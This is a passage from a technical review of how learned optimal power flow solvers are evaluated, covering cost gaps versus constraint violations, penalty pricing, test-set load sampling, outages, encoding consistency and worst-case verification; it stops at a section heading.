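Kemabonta and colleagues tested whether predictions from Microsoft's GridSFM model with a small optimality gap are also feasible. The model has about 15 million parameters and was pretrained on about 540,000 scenarios from 54 grids. They used 500 test scenarios for each of two grids, a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses and a South Carolina grid with 500 buses. The scenarios included changes in load and renewable output, reduced line ratings, the loss of a single line or generator, and combinations of these.

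For each of the 498 Texas and 488 South Carolina scenarios on which Ipopt converged, they recorded the largest active and reactive mismatch at any bus, then took the median over scenarios. The table sets these medians beside the gaps of the original model and its three fine-tuned versions:

| Grid | Fine-tuning cases | Median gap | Active mismatch | Reactive mismatch | Cases with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
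| Texas | 0 | 5.36% | 648 MW | 1,641 Mvar | 100% |
| Texas | 10 | 0.87% | 164 MW | 534 Mvar | 99.8% |
| Texas | 100 | 0.44% | 89 MW | 197 Mvar | 24.1% |
| Texas | 1,000 | 1.36% | 56 MW | 182 Mvar | 17.9% |
| South Carolina | 0 | 46.0% | 325 MW | 872 Mvar | 100% |
| South Carolina | 10 | 4.51% | 166 MW | 433 Mvar | 100% |
| South Carolina | 100 | 8.56% | 59 MW | 60 Mvar | 100% |
| South Carolina | 1,000 | 1.08% | 56 MW | 28 Mvar | 100% |

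The lowest gap in the table is 0.44%, for the Texas model fine-tuned on 100 cases. In half the scenarios, that model's predictions have a mismatch of 89 MW or more at some bus, and in 24.1% they overload a line or transformer.

GridSFM had no voltage, angle or generator-limit violations at the evaluator's thresholds. Its errors appear in the balance equations and line flows, which depend on the predicted voltages and angles. The cost calculation uses only the generator outputs, so the optimality gap doesn't include those errors. The overload shares are uncertain because the predicted voltages don't describe a possible state of the grid when the mismatches are this large. A power flow calculation from the same generator settings could show more or fewer overloads.

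The models also rank differently by gap than by violations, so choosing by cost alone would select the less feasible model in both of the following comparisons. In Texas, going from 100 to 1,000 fine-tuning cases triples the median gap but reduces both mismatches, as well as the share of cases with an overload. In South Carolina, going from 10 to 100 cases nearly doubles the gap but cuts the active mismatch by almost two-thirds.

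During training, Kemabonta and colleagues saved the version of each model with the lowest median cost gap on 40 validation cases, without considering violations. For the Texas model with 1,000 fine-tuning cases, 39 of those 40 varied only renewable output, which may help explain why its gap is higher on the full test set. In South Carolina, using the final version instead of the selected one would have raised the gap from 1.08% to 1.95%.

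Some test scenarios, 24 in Texas and 91 in South Carolina, also appeared in the fine-tuning data because a grid has a limited number of lines and generators that can fail. Removing them changed each median gap by at most 0.31 percentage points. The larger uncertainty is how far results from two synthetic grids apply to other grids. On both, every prediction still needed a conventional solver to make it feasible, although some predictions gave the solver a useful starting point.

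A small gap can also accompany small violations, and it is meaningful when it does. *Scalable Self-Supervised Learning for Multiphase AC-OPF in Distribution Systems with Topology Reconfiguration* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports negligible gaps and near-zero violations on local distribution networks of 13 to 8,500 nodes. The method includes a power flow calculation and corrects predictions whose total violation exceeds a threshold.

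### Why linear regression matches the cost so closely

In the benchmark of Liu and colleagues, linear regression has an average optimality gap of −0.003% on the 300-bus DC grid. In the dispatches it predicts, the worst non-slack generator is 44 MW outside its limits on average, and the worst line is about 5% over its rating. They explain that total cost reduces the whole dispatch to one number, so power can come from the wrong generators and overload lines while the cost barely changes.

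Linear regression also pushes the average gap towards zero. It predicts each generator's output as a weighted sum of the loads plus a constant, and chooses the weights and constant to minimise the squared error. Because the formula includes a constant, each generator's errors average exactly zero over the training set. The slack generator's error is minus the sum of the others, so it also averages zero.

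If costs are linear, the average cost error on the training set is the sum over generators of each one's price times its average error. That sum is exactly zero, however large the individual errors are. Liu and colleagues used a linear-programming solver for the DC cases, which suggests that the costs are linear. Dividing each case's cost error by its own reference cost and testing on new cases changes the result only slightly.

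The 118-bus DC results fit this explanation. With 20,000, 30,000 or 35,000 training cases, the average gap of linear regression rounds to 0.000%, but the worst generator is still 6.6 MW outside its limits on average. A mean absolute gap would stop the errors from cancelling, but it would still not detect violations.

Prediction error is no better as a substitute for measuring violations. Liu and colleagues calculate it as the mean absolute error in the non-slack generators' active outputs, divided by their mean output:

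$$\frac{\text{mean}\,|\hat P_g-P_g^*|}{\text{mean}\,|P_g^*|}\times100\%$$

On the 300-bus DC grid, the methods with the smallest prediction errors are not the ones with the smallest violations. The composite score here adds the violations for non-slack generators, the slack generator and lines:

| Method | Prediction error | Average gap | Composite violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 2.41% | −0.003% | 0.490 |
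| Plain neural network | 1.79% | −0.152% | 0.991 |
| Network trained with fixed penalties | 1.17% | 0.019% | 0.550 |
| Network trained on cost and penalties, without solved cases | 4.59% | 0.264% | 0.018 |

The network trained without solved cases has the largest prediction error of the four and by far the smallest violations. Several dispatches can have similar costs, and a prediction may be close to feasible without being close to the dispatch the reference solver chose. The network trained with fixed penalties has the smallest prediction error, but it puts the slack generator 48 MW outside its limits on average.

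A similar trade-off appears among AC methods on the 118-bus grid. Compared with the plain network, training with fixed penalties lowers the average worst reactive violation from 5.5 to 4.0 megavars, but raises the worst voltage violation from nearly zero to 0.017 p.u. The average gap falls from −0.012% to −0.426%. If the extra voltage violations are mostly above the upper limit, they could explain part of that drop, because higher voltages reduce current and therefore losses.

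### What more training data improves

More training data reduces prediction error much faster than it reduces reactive-power violations. Liu and colleagues trained several methods on between 1,000 and 35,000 cases of the 118-bus grid and tested them all on the same held-out cases. These are the AC results for the plain neural network, with the largest reactive violation in each case averaged over cases:

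| Training cases | Prediction error | Reactive violation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.29% | 9.8 Mvar | 0.018% |
| 5,000 | 0.54% | 7.4 Mvar | −0.002% |
| 12,000 | 0.29% | 5.4 Mvar | 0.008% |
| 20,000 | 0.22% | 8.7 Mvar | 0.002% |
| 30,000 | 0.17% | 4.8 Mvar | −0.009% |
| 35,000 | 0.22% | 5.6 Mvar | −0.018% |

Between the smallest and largest training sets, the prediction error falls by a factor of six, but the reactive violation falls by a factor of less than two. With 1,000 training cases, the optimality gap is already within 0.02% of zero, while the worst generator is still almost 10 megavars outside its reactive limits on average. Someone who checked only the gap would wrongly conclude that the network had no room to improve.

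Liu and colleagues fit a power law to each measure $m$ as the number of training cases $N$ grows:

$$m(N)=A\left(\frac{N}{10{,}000}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The fitted exponent $\alpha$ is −0.555 for the plain network's prediction error and −0.154 for its reactive violation. At these rates, halving the prediction error takes about 3.5 times the data, while halving the reactive violation takes about 90 times. The second figure is rough because the reactive results are noisy, and the power law explains only about half their variation on a logarithmic scale.

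This is partly because the prediction error covers active power, while reactive violations depend mostly on errors in the voltage settings. The voltage errors fall with more data, but more slowly than the error in active power.

In other methods, some violations grow as predictions improve. One hybrid corrects reactive outputs after the first power flow calculation. Its prediction error falls from 2.99% with 1,000 training cases to 0.17% with 35,000, but its reactive-power violation rises from 2.9 to 8.6 megavars. For the plain network on DC-OPF, prediction error falls from 1.79% to 0.32%, while the worst generator's active-power violation rises from 0.1 to 1.3 MW.

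Satisfying the balance equations can increase the prediction error. Liu and colleagues tested a network that is trained on optimality conditions and predicts reactive outputs directly. On the 300-bus grid, its reactive outputs differ from the reference by 4.4% on average, but they don't satisfy the balance equations. A power flow calculation from the same generator settings gives reactive outputs that satisfy the equations but differ from the reference by 10.6%.

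### Put a price on each violation

Chen and colleagues add a charge for violations to the predicted cost before they calculate the gap. They argue that a fair comparison between feasible and infeasible predictions requires it. For economic dispatch, their penalised gap is

$$\frac{\hat f+1{,}500\,E+3{,}500\,|S|+1{,}100\,R-f_{\text{ref}}}{f_{\text{ref}}}$$

Here $E$ is the total overload on all lines, $S$ is the difference between total supply and demand, and $R$ is the shortage of reserves, all in megawatts. The reference cost $f_{\text{ref}}$ also includes the charge for any overload in the reference solution. Chen and colleagues base the prices on those of MISO, a US grid operator. The \$3,500 is MISO's value of lost load, an estimate of what a megawatt-hour of unserved demand costs customers.

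In the two-bus example, the 6 MW overload adds \$9,000 to the generation cost of \$8,820, for a total of \$17,820, or 98% above the optimum. The 3 MW shortfall adds \$10,500 to a generation cost of \$8,850, for a total 115% above the optimum.

| Dispatch | Gap | Penalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Line not full, no violation | +2% | +2% |
| Line overloaded by 6 MW | −2% | +98% |
| 3 MW unserved | −1.7% | +115% |
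| 6 MW overload and 3.6 MW surplus | 0% | +240% |

The penalty reverses the order. The only feasible dispatch of the four had the highest gap, and now it has the lowest.

The effect is just as large in the tests by Chen and colleagues. On the 300-bus grid, the plain neural network has a typical imbalance of 50 MW, which costs \$175,000 an hour at \$3,500 per megawatt. Its average penalised gap is 70%, compared with 1.4% for their method, which adjusts each prediction to balance supply and demand.

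A penalised gap still doesn't show what is wrong with a prediction. On the 9,241-bus grid, the average penalised gap is 33.2% for the earlier design DeepOPF and 33.8% for another design, LOOP. DeepOPF balances supply and demand in only 3% of cases, with a typical imbalance of 638 MW in the rest. LOOP always satisfies the balance equation and generator limits, so its gap comes from expensive generation, line overloads or both.

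The formula also must change for learned solvers that predict voltages or angles. In economic dispatch, one equation balances total supply and demand, so $S$ is a single number for the whole grid. If a neural network in the two-bus example predicts both generator outputs correctly but gets the angle wrong, total supply still equals total demand. The formula then penalises only the overload and gives a gap of 100%. Penalising the 6 MW mismatch at each bus raises the gap to 567%.

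### A precedent in the GO Competition

Pricing violations is also an established way to compare conventional solvers. The US research agency ARPA-E launched the Grid Optimization (GO) Competition in 2018, and 27 teams entered the first challenge. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues, 2022) describes its objective as the generation cost plus penalties for line overloads and for active and reactive power imbalance at every bus. The final event had 352 problems, on grids of up to 30,000 buses.

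The competition priced some violations in dollars but kept voltage and generator limits as hard constraints, which the organisers checked separately. This avoids having to set a dollar penalty for a voltage of 0.93 p.u.

The first challenge also included the state of the grid after each of thousands of possible equipment failures. It averaged the penalties over those failures, so a severe violation after one of them could be hidden. The later objective in *GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the penalty for the worst failure as well as the average, so a single dangerous failure counts in full.

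### How much depends on the prices

The obvious objection is that whoever sets the prices can decide the result. In the two-bus example, an overload price of $c$ dollars per megawatt gives the dispatch with 206 MW on the line a penalised gap of

$$\frac{6\,(c-30)}{9{,}000}$$

The penalised gap is 98% at a price of \$1,500, 4.7% at \$100 and −0.7% at \$20. Unless the price exceeds the constraint's multiplier, which is 30 here, the violation still saves money. Above that, the gap has the right sign, but its size depends mostly on the price.

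Prices can also change which violation looks worse. With overloads priced at \$1,500, the 3 MW shortfall scores worse than the 6 MW overload only if the price of imbalance is above \$2,990. MISO's price is \$3,500, so a grid operator with a slightly lower estimate of the value of lost load would rank the two dispatches the other way round.

The prices are less arbitrary for line limits, because the US dispatch programs that Van Hentenryck describes already price overloads. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the reference solver minimises generation cost plus the same \$1,500 charge for overloads, so using that price to score predictions applies the solver's own objective.

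With a constant price per megawatt, the charge does not depend on the line's rating or on how the overload is spread across lines. One line 6 MW over its limit is charged the same as six lines each 1 MW over. The first GO challenge allowed for a price that rises with the size of the overload, which can make the single large overload cost more.

Averaging can also rank a solver that overloads the line above one that never violates a limit. In the two-bus problem, a solver that finds the optimum 99 times in 100 and overloads the line by 6 MW once has a mean penalised gap of 0.98%, while a solver that always sends 194 MW stays within the limits but has a gap of 2%.

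An evaluator can repeat the comparison with different penalty prices to test how much they affect the ranking. In the two-bus example, sending 194 MW has a lower penalised cost than the overloaded dispatch at any overload price above \$60, and than the dispatch with unserved demand at any imbalance price above \$110. Both thresholds are far below the prices MISO uses, so those conclusions are safe. The order of the two infeasible dispatches depends on the exact prices, so their violations in megawatts are more informative than their penalised gaps.

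## Test under heavier loads, outages and re-encoded inputs

Violations, cost gaps and penalised gaps apply only to the cases in the test set. Most test sets cover a narrow range of demand on a single grid with every line in service, so a network can score well because the cases are easy.

### How load sampling narrows the test

PGLib supplies one snapshot of each grid, and researchers create thousands of cases from it by varying the loads. According to Klamkin and colleagues, most published work varies each load independently. Total demand then hardly changes, because increases at some buses cancel decreases at others.

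Suppose each load varies uniformly within 20% of its nominal value. Its standard deviation is $0.2/\sqrt3$, or 11.5% of nominal. For $n$ equal loads, the relative standard deviation of the total is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

The spread is 1.2% for the 99 loads on the 118-bus grid and 0.4% for the 673 loads on a 1,354-bus grid. Unequal loads would make it somewhat larger. On the day of Korean grid data that Song and colleagues used, demand rose 24%, from 47,320 MW at 4 a.m. to 58,834 MW at 7 p.m.

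Widening the range of each load can add little variation to the total load. *Revisiting Deep AC-OPF* (2025) varies each load by up to 50%, but with 99 equal loads the standard deviation of the total is only 2.9%.

Line flows vary just as little. Suppose a region has 100 loads of 10 MW each, supplied over one line rated at 1,100 MW. If the loads vary independently by up to 20%, the region's demand has a standard deviation of 11.5 MW around 1,000 MW. The line's limit is almost nine standard deviations above that average, so practically no test case reaches it, and the test would show no violations even if the neural network had never learned the limit.

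PGLearn adds a scaling factor that all loads share:

$$\tilde p_i=b\,\epsilon_i^p\,p_i,\qquad \tilde q_i=b\,\epsilon_i^q\,q_i,\qquad b\sim U(b_l,b_u),\qquad \epsilon_i^p,\epsilon_i^q\sim U(0.8,\,1.2)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the nominal active and reactive demand of load $i$, and $U$ is a uniform distribution. The program draws $b$ once per case and the $\epsilon$ values separately for each load. With $b=1.1$ and $\epsilon_i^p=0.9$, a 100 MW load becomes 99 MW. To choose the range of $b$, Klamkin and colleagues scaled up the nominal loads in steps of 10% until the problem became infeasible, then set a range 40 percentage points wide, from 80% to 120% on the 118-bus grid and from 70% to 110% on the 1,354-bus grid.

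The shared factor raises the standard deviation of total demand to about 11.5% of nominal. In the example region, a factor between 80% and 120% pushes demand above 1,100 MW in about a quarter of cases, and local generators then have to supply the excess.

Klamkin and colleagues compared the two kinds of sampling on the 1,354-bus grid. Independent sampling produced a narrow range of total demand and little variety in the flow on an example line. They expect models trained on such data to work only within that range, but the comparison did not test any models. *PFΔ* (2025), a benchmark for power flow calculations, also found too little variety when loads vary independently by up to 20%.

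### Cases that the reference solver could not solve

Most test sets keep only the cases that the reference solver could solve. PGLearn is stricter and sets a case aside if the solver fails on any of three versions of the problem: AC-OPF, DC-OPF or the second-order cone relaxation.

This filter removes the most cases when the grid is under the most stress. Suppose a researcher generates 1,000 cases at light load and 1,000 at heavy load, and the optimisation solver solves all the light-load cases but only 100 of the heavy-load ones. If a learned solver's average violation is 1 MW at light load and 50 MW at heavy load, its average over the 1,100 remaining cases is 5.5 MW. Even if the 900 removed cases were no worse than the other heavy-load cases, the average over all 2,000 would be 25.5 MW.

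A missing case isn't necessarily infeasible, because a solver can fail on a problem that has a solution. The solver failed on five of the 23 Korean snapshots, at demands between 49,120 and 57,559 MW, but succeeded at the day's peak of 58,834 MW. The real grid kept running in those five hours, so it had some workable operating point, though perhaps not one that met every limit in the model.

An evaluator can still measure violations in these cases, because only the cost gap and the prediction error need a reference solution. Song and colleagues measured them for GraphOPF after fine-tuning it on 15 cases from each snapshot. In one of the five hours, 99.91% of buses were within their voltage limits on average, so about four of the 4,515 were outside them. They suggest using GraphOPF when a conventional solver fails. Its dispatches would give an operator a starting point, but these results don't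 show that the dispatches are safe to use unchanged.

*A Principled Framework to Evaluate Quality of AC-OPF Datasets for Machine Learning* (2025) instead makes unsolvable cases solvable by letting the solver adjust the sampled loads until a solution exists. This keeps difficult regions in the dataset but removes the unsolvable cases, which a test set needs to check whether a learned solver can recognise impossible demands.

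### Two load shifts on the 118-bus grid

Liu and colleagues trained the methods in ML-OPF-Bench on 118-bus cases in which each load has a standard deviation of 12%. They then tested the models without retraining under two other conditions. The wider-variation test raises the standard deviation to 25% and keeps the same operating limits. The heavy-load test uses a congested version of the grid from PGLib, with higher loads and different operating limits.

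These are the results for the plain neural network on DC-OPF. The violations are means of maxima:

| Measure | Typical loads | Wider variation | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% |
| Non-slack generator outside its limits | 2.1 MW | 7.4 MW | 813 MW |
| Slack generator outside its limits | 0 MW | 0 MW | 1,800 MW |
| Line overload | 0.9% | 2.5% | 146% |
| Average cost gap | 0.001% | −0.052% | −29.2% |

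Wider variation worsened results moderately. Across methods and measures, the median increase was about threefold for DC-OPF and twofold for AC-OPF. Under heavy load, the plain network's dispatches were unusable. Their optimality gap was large and negative because they violated constraints, with the slack generator 1,800 MW outside its limits.

AC-OPF results were no better. The plain network's prediction error rose from 0.306% to 87.063%. For the graph neural network, the power flow calculation converged in none of the heavy-load cases, so there are no violation figures to report.

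Training penalties did not prevent the failure:

| DC method under heavy load | Prediction error | Slack generator outside its limits | Line overload | Average cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 78.0% | 1,800 MW | 146% | −29.2% |
| Network trained with fixed penalties | 66.4% | 2,844 MW | 212% | −30.3% |
| Network trained on cost and penalties, without solved cases | 66.2% | 2,788 MW | 210% | −30.3% |
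| Linear regression | 79.3% | 1,270 MW | 146% | −28.9% |
| Projection onto the feasible region | 13.2% | 0 MW | 0% | +3.8% |

Five methods include constraint terms in their training loss. Under heavy load, their composite violation scores range from 28.5 to 34.8, all above the plain network's 27.6. The penalties used the training grid's limits, and the networks' weights did not change after training. At run time the networks' inputs include the demand but not the new limits, so their outputs cannot adjust to those limits.

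The projection method does use the new limits. It starts from a neural network's prediction $\hat P_g$ and solves a small optimisation problem:

$$\min_{P_g}\ \tfrac12\|P_g-\hat P_g\|^2\quad\text{subject to the current generator limits, line limits and power balance}$$

The result is the feasible dispatch nearest to the prediction, not the cheapest one, which explains the positive gap of 3.8%. For AC-OPF, feasibility recovery also applies the new constraints. Its prediction error and violations under heavy load round to zero, but those figures mostly measure the conventional solver it calls. Liu and colleagues likewise caution against crediting the neural network with all of this advantage, and achieving it also takes computing time.

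The heavy-load test changes loads and limits together, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from each. Testing the new loads with the old limits, and the old loads with the new limits, would separate the two effects. There is some evidence that load matters by itself. In tests on six grids, Jin and colleagues found that prediction error generally increases with total load. They also found that architectures which distinguish generators from loads and buses perform better at high loads than those that treat every node alike.

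### Line and generator outages

An outage changes the optimisation problem. Losing a line alters the admittance matrix, and losing a generator sets both of its output limits to zero. The evaluator has to use the altered data when computing violations. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry 75 MW each. If one trips and the dispatch stays the same, the other carries 150 MW and is 50% over its rating. An evaluator that still used the old matrix would compute 75 MW on each line and report no violation.

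Most outage tests check whether a learned solver can find a new dispatch after the failure. This is easier to pass than the security requirement that PJM and European operators apply to the dispatch already in use.

Park, Song and colleagues (2026), in *UNION*, trained one model on seven grids, including the Korean one, and tested it under line and generator outages on four of them without retraining. A power flow calculation on the post-outage grid computes the rest of the solution from the predicted setpoints, and a restoration step then adjusts the generators to remove violations. In normal operation, 99.56% of the final dispatches satisfy every limit, with an average optimality gap of 1.23%. They report that performance remains similar under outages.

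These are strong results, and the evaluation counts failed restorations as infeasible instead of dropping them. But the results measure the whole procedure, including the restoration step, not just the neural network.

A method can also take the new grid data as input at every step of its calculation. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Loop-OPF*, build a neural network from the iterations of an optimisation algorithm for DC-OPF. With the line limits written as $Hp\le g$, where $p$ is the dispatch, each iteration updates their multipliers $\nu$ by

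$$\nu^{k+1}=\max\left(0,\ \nu^k+\sigma\,(Hp^k-g)\right)$$

While a line is overloaded, its multiplier grows, and the next update of $p$ shifts generation to reduce the overload. When a line trips, the operator replaces $H$ and $g$, and the same updates move $p$ towards satisfying the new limits. Training sets only the step sizes, such as $\sigma$, which affect how fast the updates converge.

If the iterations converge, the dispatch is feasible and optimal for the altered grid, provided that a feasible dispatch exists and the other standard conditions hold. This guarantee doesn't cover a calculation that stops early, so an evaluator should measure violations after the number of iterations the operator will allow.

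### Grids that were not in the training data

A completely new grid is a harder test than an outage. Jin and colleagues trained models on one or two small grids and tested them on another without fine-tuning. They compared an ordinary transformer with a typed transformer, which has separate weights for buses, generators and loads. Each cell gives the solution error followed by the violation score, which combines power-balance mismatches and line overloads:

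| Training grids (buses) | Test grid | Transformer trained to copy solutions | Typed transformer trained to copy solutions | Typed transformer trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57 | 4.74 / 5.05 | 5.30 / 2.06 | 5.31 / 0.23 |
| 30 | 118 | 1.91 / 9.12 | 2.03 / 3.77 | 2.03 / 1.26 |
| 57 and 118 | 30 | 1.12 / 4.85 | 0.47 / 2.29 | 0.55 / 0.24 |
| 30 and 118 | 57 | 5.68 / 1.99 | 5.63 / 1.48 | 5.23 / 0.02 |
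| 30 and 57 | 118 | 2.01 / 26.30 | 6.17 / 12.26 | 2.84 / 0.91 |

Solution error predicts constraint violations poorly here. When the models are trained on the 30-bus grid and tested on the 118-bus grid, the ordinary transformer has the lowest error but about seven times the violation score of the typed transformer with penalties. Adding the 57-bus grid to the ordinary transformer's training data barely changes its error but nearly triples its violation score.

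Penalties help in this test, unlike under the heavy load in ML-OPF-Bench. They reduce the typed transformer's violation score by a factor of 3 to 82. These models also receive the new grid's layout and line ratings as inputs.

The remaining violations may still be large. On the 118-bus grid, where the average load is 36 MW per bus, a score of 0.91 could mean a root-mean-square mismatch of 91 MVA per bus, or about 8 MVA if the published scores omit the division by $\sqrt N$.

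### The same grid in a different encoding

Some choices in a data file, such as the order of the buses, have no physical meaning. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) tests whether such choices affect predictions. Metamorphic testing compares a program's outputs for related inputs, so it does not require the correct output.

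They defined thirteen ways to re-encode the inputs without changing the electrical problem. Eight change things like the order of buses, the stored direction of a line or the choice of reference bus. The other five change how components are recorded, for example by splitting a generator into two halves or adding a load of zero.

Moving the reference bus shows how a test works. Take a grid with buses A, B and C, where A is the reference:

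1. Run the learned solver on the original file. Suppose it predicts angles of 0, −0.10 and −0.15 radians.
2. Make B the reference bus in the file and change nothing else. Power flows depend only on differences between angles, so the same physical state now has angles of 0.10, 0 and −0.05.
3. Run the learned solver on the new file. Suppose it predicts 0.12, 0 and −0.03.
4. Subtract A's new angle from all three, which gives 0, −0.12 and −0.15.
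5. Compare this with the original prediction. Bus B differs by 0.02 radians. On a line from A to B with a susceptance of 10 p.u., that changes the flow by about 20 MW.

Peng and Nair score the difference by computing the mean absolute change in each of four outputs (voltage magnitude, voltage angle, active generation and reactive generation) and dividing it by $10^{-6}$ in per unit or radians. The largest of the four ratios is the discrepancy, and a value above 1 is a failure. In the example, the mean angle change is $0.02/3$ radians, so the discrepancy is about 6,700.

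They also checked, on a sample of cases, that a conventional solver finds the same optimal cost before and after each change. They left out one combination, splitting components on a 14-bus grid, because the relative difference in cost was $7\times10^{-9}$, above their limit of $10^{-9}$.

All 17 configurations tested failed at least six of the thirteen tests. Only two, GridSFM and Argonne National Laboratory's LUMINA, were trained models released by their developers. The other 15 had random weights, so their failures show that the designs don't guarantee consistency, but don't show how trained versions would behave. The threshold is very strict, but every configuration still failed at least four tests after the threshold was loosened a thousandfold.

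Reordering the rows in GridSFM's input file changed the cost of its predicted dispatch by a median of 23.4% of the reference cost. Peng and Nair traced some of this inconsistency to the model's preprocessing, which chooses up to 64 landmark buses partly by their position in the file.

Two different predictions for the same grid could both satisfy every constraint, because AC-OPF can have several valid solutions. A model could also make the same infeasible prediction for every encoding, so a consistency test doesn't measure feasibility. The GridSFM predictions behind these cost changes were all infeasible.

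An evaluator can combine the two checks by measuring violations on several encodings of each case and recording the worst. Peng and Nair did this with 53 versions of each of 50 test cases on a 500-bus grid. They trained four models with and without re-encoded examples and reported the 95th percentile of the worst power-balance mismatch for each. Training on re-encoded examples lowered this figure for all four models, but the best result was still 33.5 p.u., or 3,350 MW at a single bus. The 53 versions of a case are repeated measurements, so the sample size remains 50.

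The computing hardware can also change the encoding. One of the four models took as input the eigenvectors of a matrix describing the grid's connections. Peng and Nair computed them on a GPU for training and on a CPU for testing. Eigenvectors are not unique, and the two calculations gave different ones. For the version trained without re-encoded examples, this difference raised the average prediction error from 0.0125 to 0.0885, with the same weights and grid data.

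## Bound the worst case over all inputs

However varied a test set is, the operator will meet demands that are not in it. Statistics can bound how often a learned solver violates a constraint on new cases, but bounding how large the violations can be requires analysing the neural network itself.

### What 5,000 clean cases show

Suppose a learned solver passes all of 5,000 independent test cases. If its true violation rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{5000}$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

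$$(1-p)^{5000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{5{,}000}=0.06\%$$

An operator who dispatches every five minutes does so 105,120 times a year, so a violation rate of 0.06% would mean about 63 violations a year. Showing that the rate is below one a year takes about 315,000 test cases with no violations.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the conditions the solver will meet in use. Recorded grid data violate this assumption because demand hardly changes in five minutes. A run of 5,000 consecutive snapshots covers only 17 days. If the 12 snapshots in each hour are practically identical, the run is equivalent to about 417 independent cases, and the upper limit rises to 0.7%, or about 755 violations a year.

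Synthetic cases can be independent, but the limit then holds only for the distribution that produced them. Giraud and colleagues drew each load between 60% and 100% of its nominal value, with a correlation of 0.75 between loads. A different correlation could give a different violation rate.

Conformal prediction extends this reasoning to the size of violations. The evaluator records the largest violation in each case held out of training, sorts these values and picks one near the top as a limit. With 5,000 cases, a new case has at most a $5/5{,}001$ chance, or about 0.1%, of exceeding the fifth-largest value. As *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) explains, the method works with any predictive model and requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The guarantee is an average over all cases,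 so violations above the limit could still be concentrated on winter evenings. It also doesn't limit how large the violations in the remaining 0.1% of cases can be.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) derives bounds on the expected probability of violating a constraint in general optimisation problems, and *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the cost gap. Researchers working on learned OPF solvers have also sought a stronger guarantee that covers every input in a stated range.

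### Search for the worst case with an optimiser

Random sampling rarely finds the worst case, because the worst case often requires an unusual combination of loads. For example, a line might be overloaded only when ten particular loads are all in the top tenth of their ranges. If the loads are sampled independently and uniformly, that happens in one sample in ten billion.

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) replaced sampling with an optimisation problem that maximises the violation, with demand as a variable. They studied DC-OPF and neural networks that predict the output of every generator except the slack generator.

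The difficulty is to write the neural network as a set of constraints. It consists of linear steps and ReLU units. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes on a positive input and replaces a negative one with zero, so its output is $z=\max(0,u)$. If the input $u$ is known to lie between $u^{\min}<0$ and $u^{\max}>0$, four linear constraints and a variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1 reproduce the unit exactly:

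$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge u,\qquad z\le u^{\max}\,b,\qquad z\le u-u^{\min}(1-b)$$

When $b=0$, the first and third constraints force $z=0$. When $b=1$, the second and fourth force $z=u$. The DC line flows and the slack equation are linear too, so the whole search is a mixed-integer linear program:

$$\max_{d,\,b}\ \nu\qquad\text{subject to the neural network's constraints and}\quad 0.6\,d^{\max}\le d\le d^{\max}$$

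Here $d$ is the vector of loads and $\nu$ is the largest violation of a generator or line limit. The neural networks had 150 ReLU units each, which allows $2^{150}$ combinations of zeros and ones. The optimiser can discard large groups of these combinations once it has shown that none of them gives a larger violation than the largest found so far. If it finishes, $\nu$ is the exact worst case, and the solution includes a demand pattern that causes this violation.

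Venzke and colleagues trained five neural networks for each of seven grids and averaged the results. These are the figures for six of the grids:

| Grid | Generator violation, test average | Generator violation, largest in 100,000 samples | Generator violation, worst case | Line overload, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 0.07 MW | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 39 buses | 0.7 MW | 52 MW | 271 MW | 120 MW |
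| 57 buses | 0.2 MW | 4.2 MW | 24 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 buses | 8.2 MW | 149 MW | 998 MW | 511 MW |
| 162 buses | 9.1 MW | 228 MW | 1,563 MW | 974 MW |
| 300 buses | 15 MW | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 3,449 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, the average cost gap rounds to 0.00%, yet some demand pattern puts a generator 998 MW outside its limits, almost a quarter of the grid's maximum load. The largest such violation in 100,000 samples was less than a sixth of that. The worst line overload was 33 times the largest sampled one. The worst cost gap was only 1.6% of the cost at full load, so an evaluator who checked only the worst-case cost gap would have found nothing alarming.

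The 57-bus result is a useful guarantee in the other direction. It shows that no combination of loads in the range overloads a line.

The slack generator had the worst generator violation in 18 of the 35 neural networks, because it absorbs the errors of all the others. The worst cases lay at the edge of the load range, so Venzke and colleagues suggest training on a wider range of loads than will occur in use. On three grids, they took the same neural networks, trained on loads of 60% to 100%, and checked them only between 68% and 92%. All the worst-case figures fell to less than a fifth of their original values.

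These results have two limitations. To save time, the search fixes every ReLU unit that was always on or always off in the samples, which was more than half of the units. The search therefore excludes any demand pattern that would switch one of those units, so the result is exact only if none of them can switch anywhere in the range. The range also lets every load vary independently, so the worst case may be a pattern that never occurs, such as one town at full demand while its neighbour is at 60%. An evaluator could exclude such patterns, because the method accepts any linear restriction on the loads.

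The approach becomes slow when the problem is larger or nonlinear. The final optimisation for violations took 1.4 minutes on average on a laptop. The worst cost gap is harder to find because the program must also contain the conditions for the optimal dispatch, and three hours were not enough for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids. *Compact Optimality Verification for Optimization Proxies* (2024) addresses that problem for DC-OPF on grids of up to 1,354 buses, with a limit of six hours per case.

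In AC-OPF, line flows depend on products of voltages, so the program is no longer linear. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) reports that an earlier attempt to find the worst line overload on a 39-bus grid did not finish within five hours.

### Propagate linear bounds

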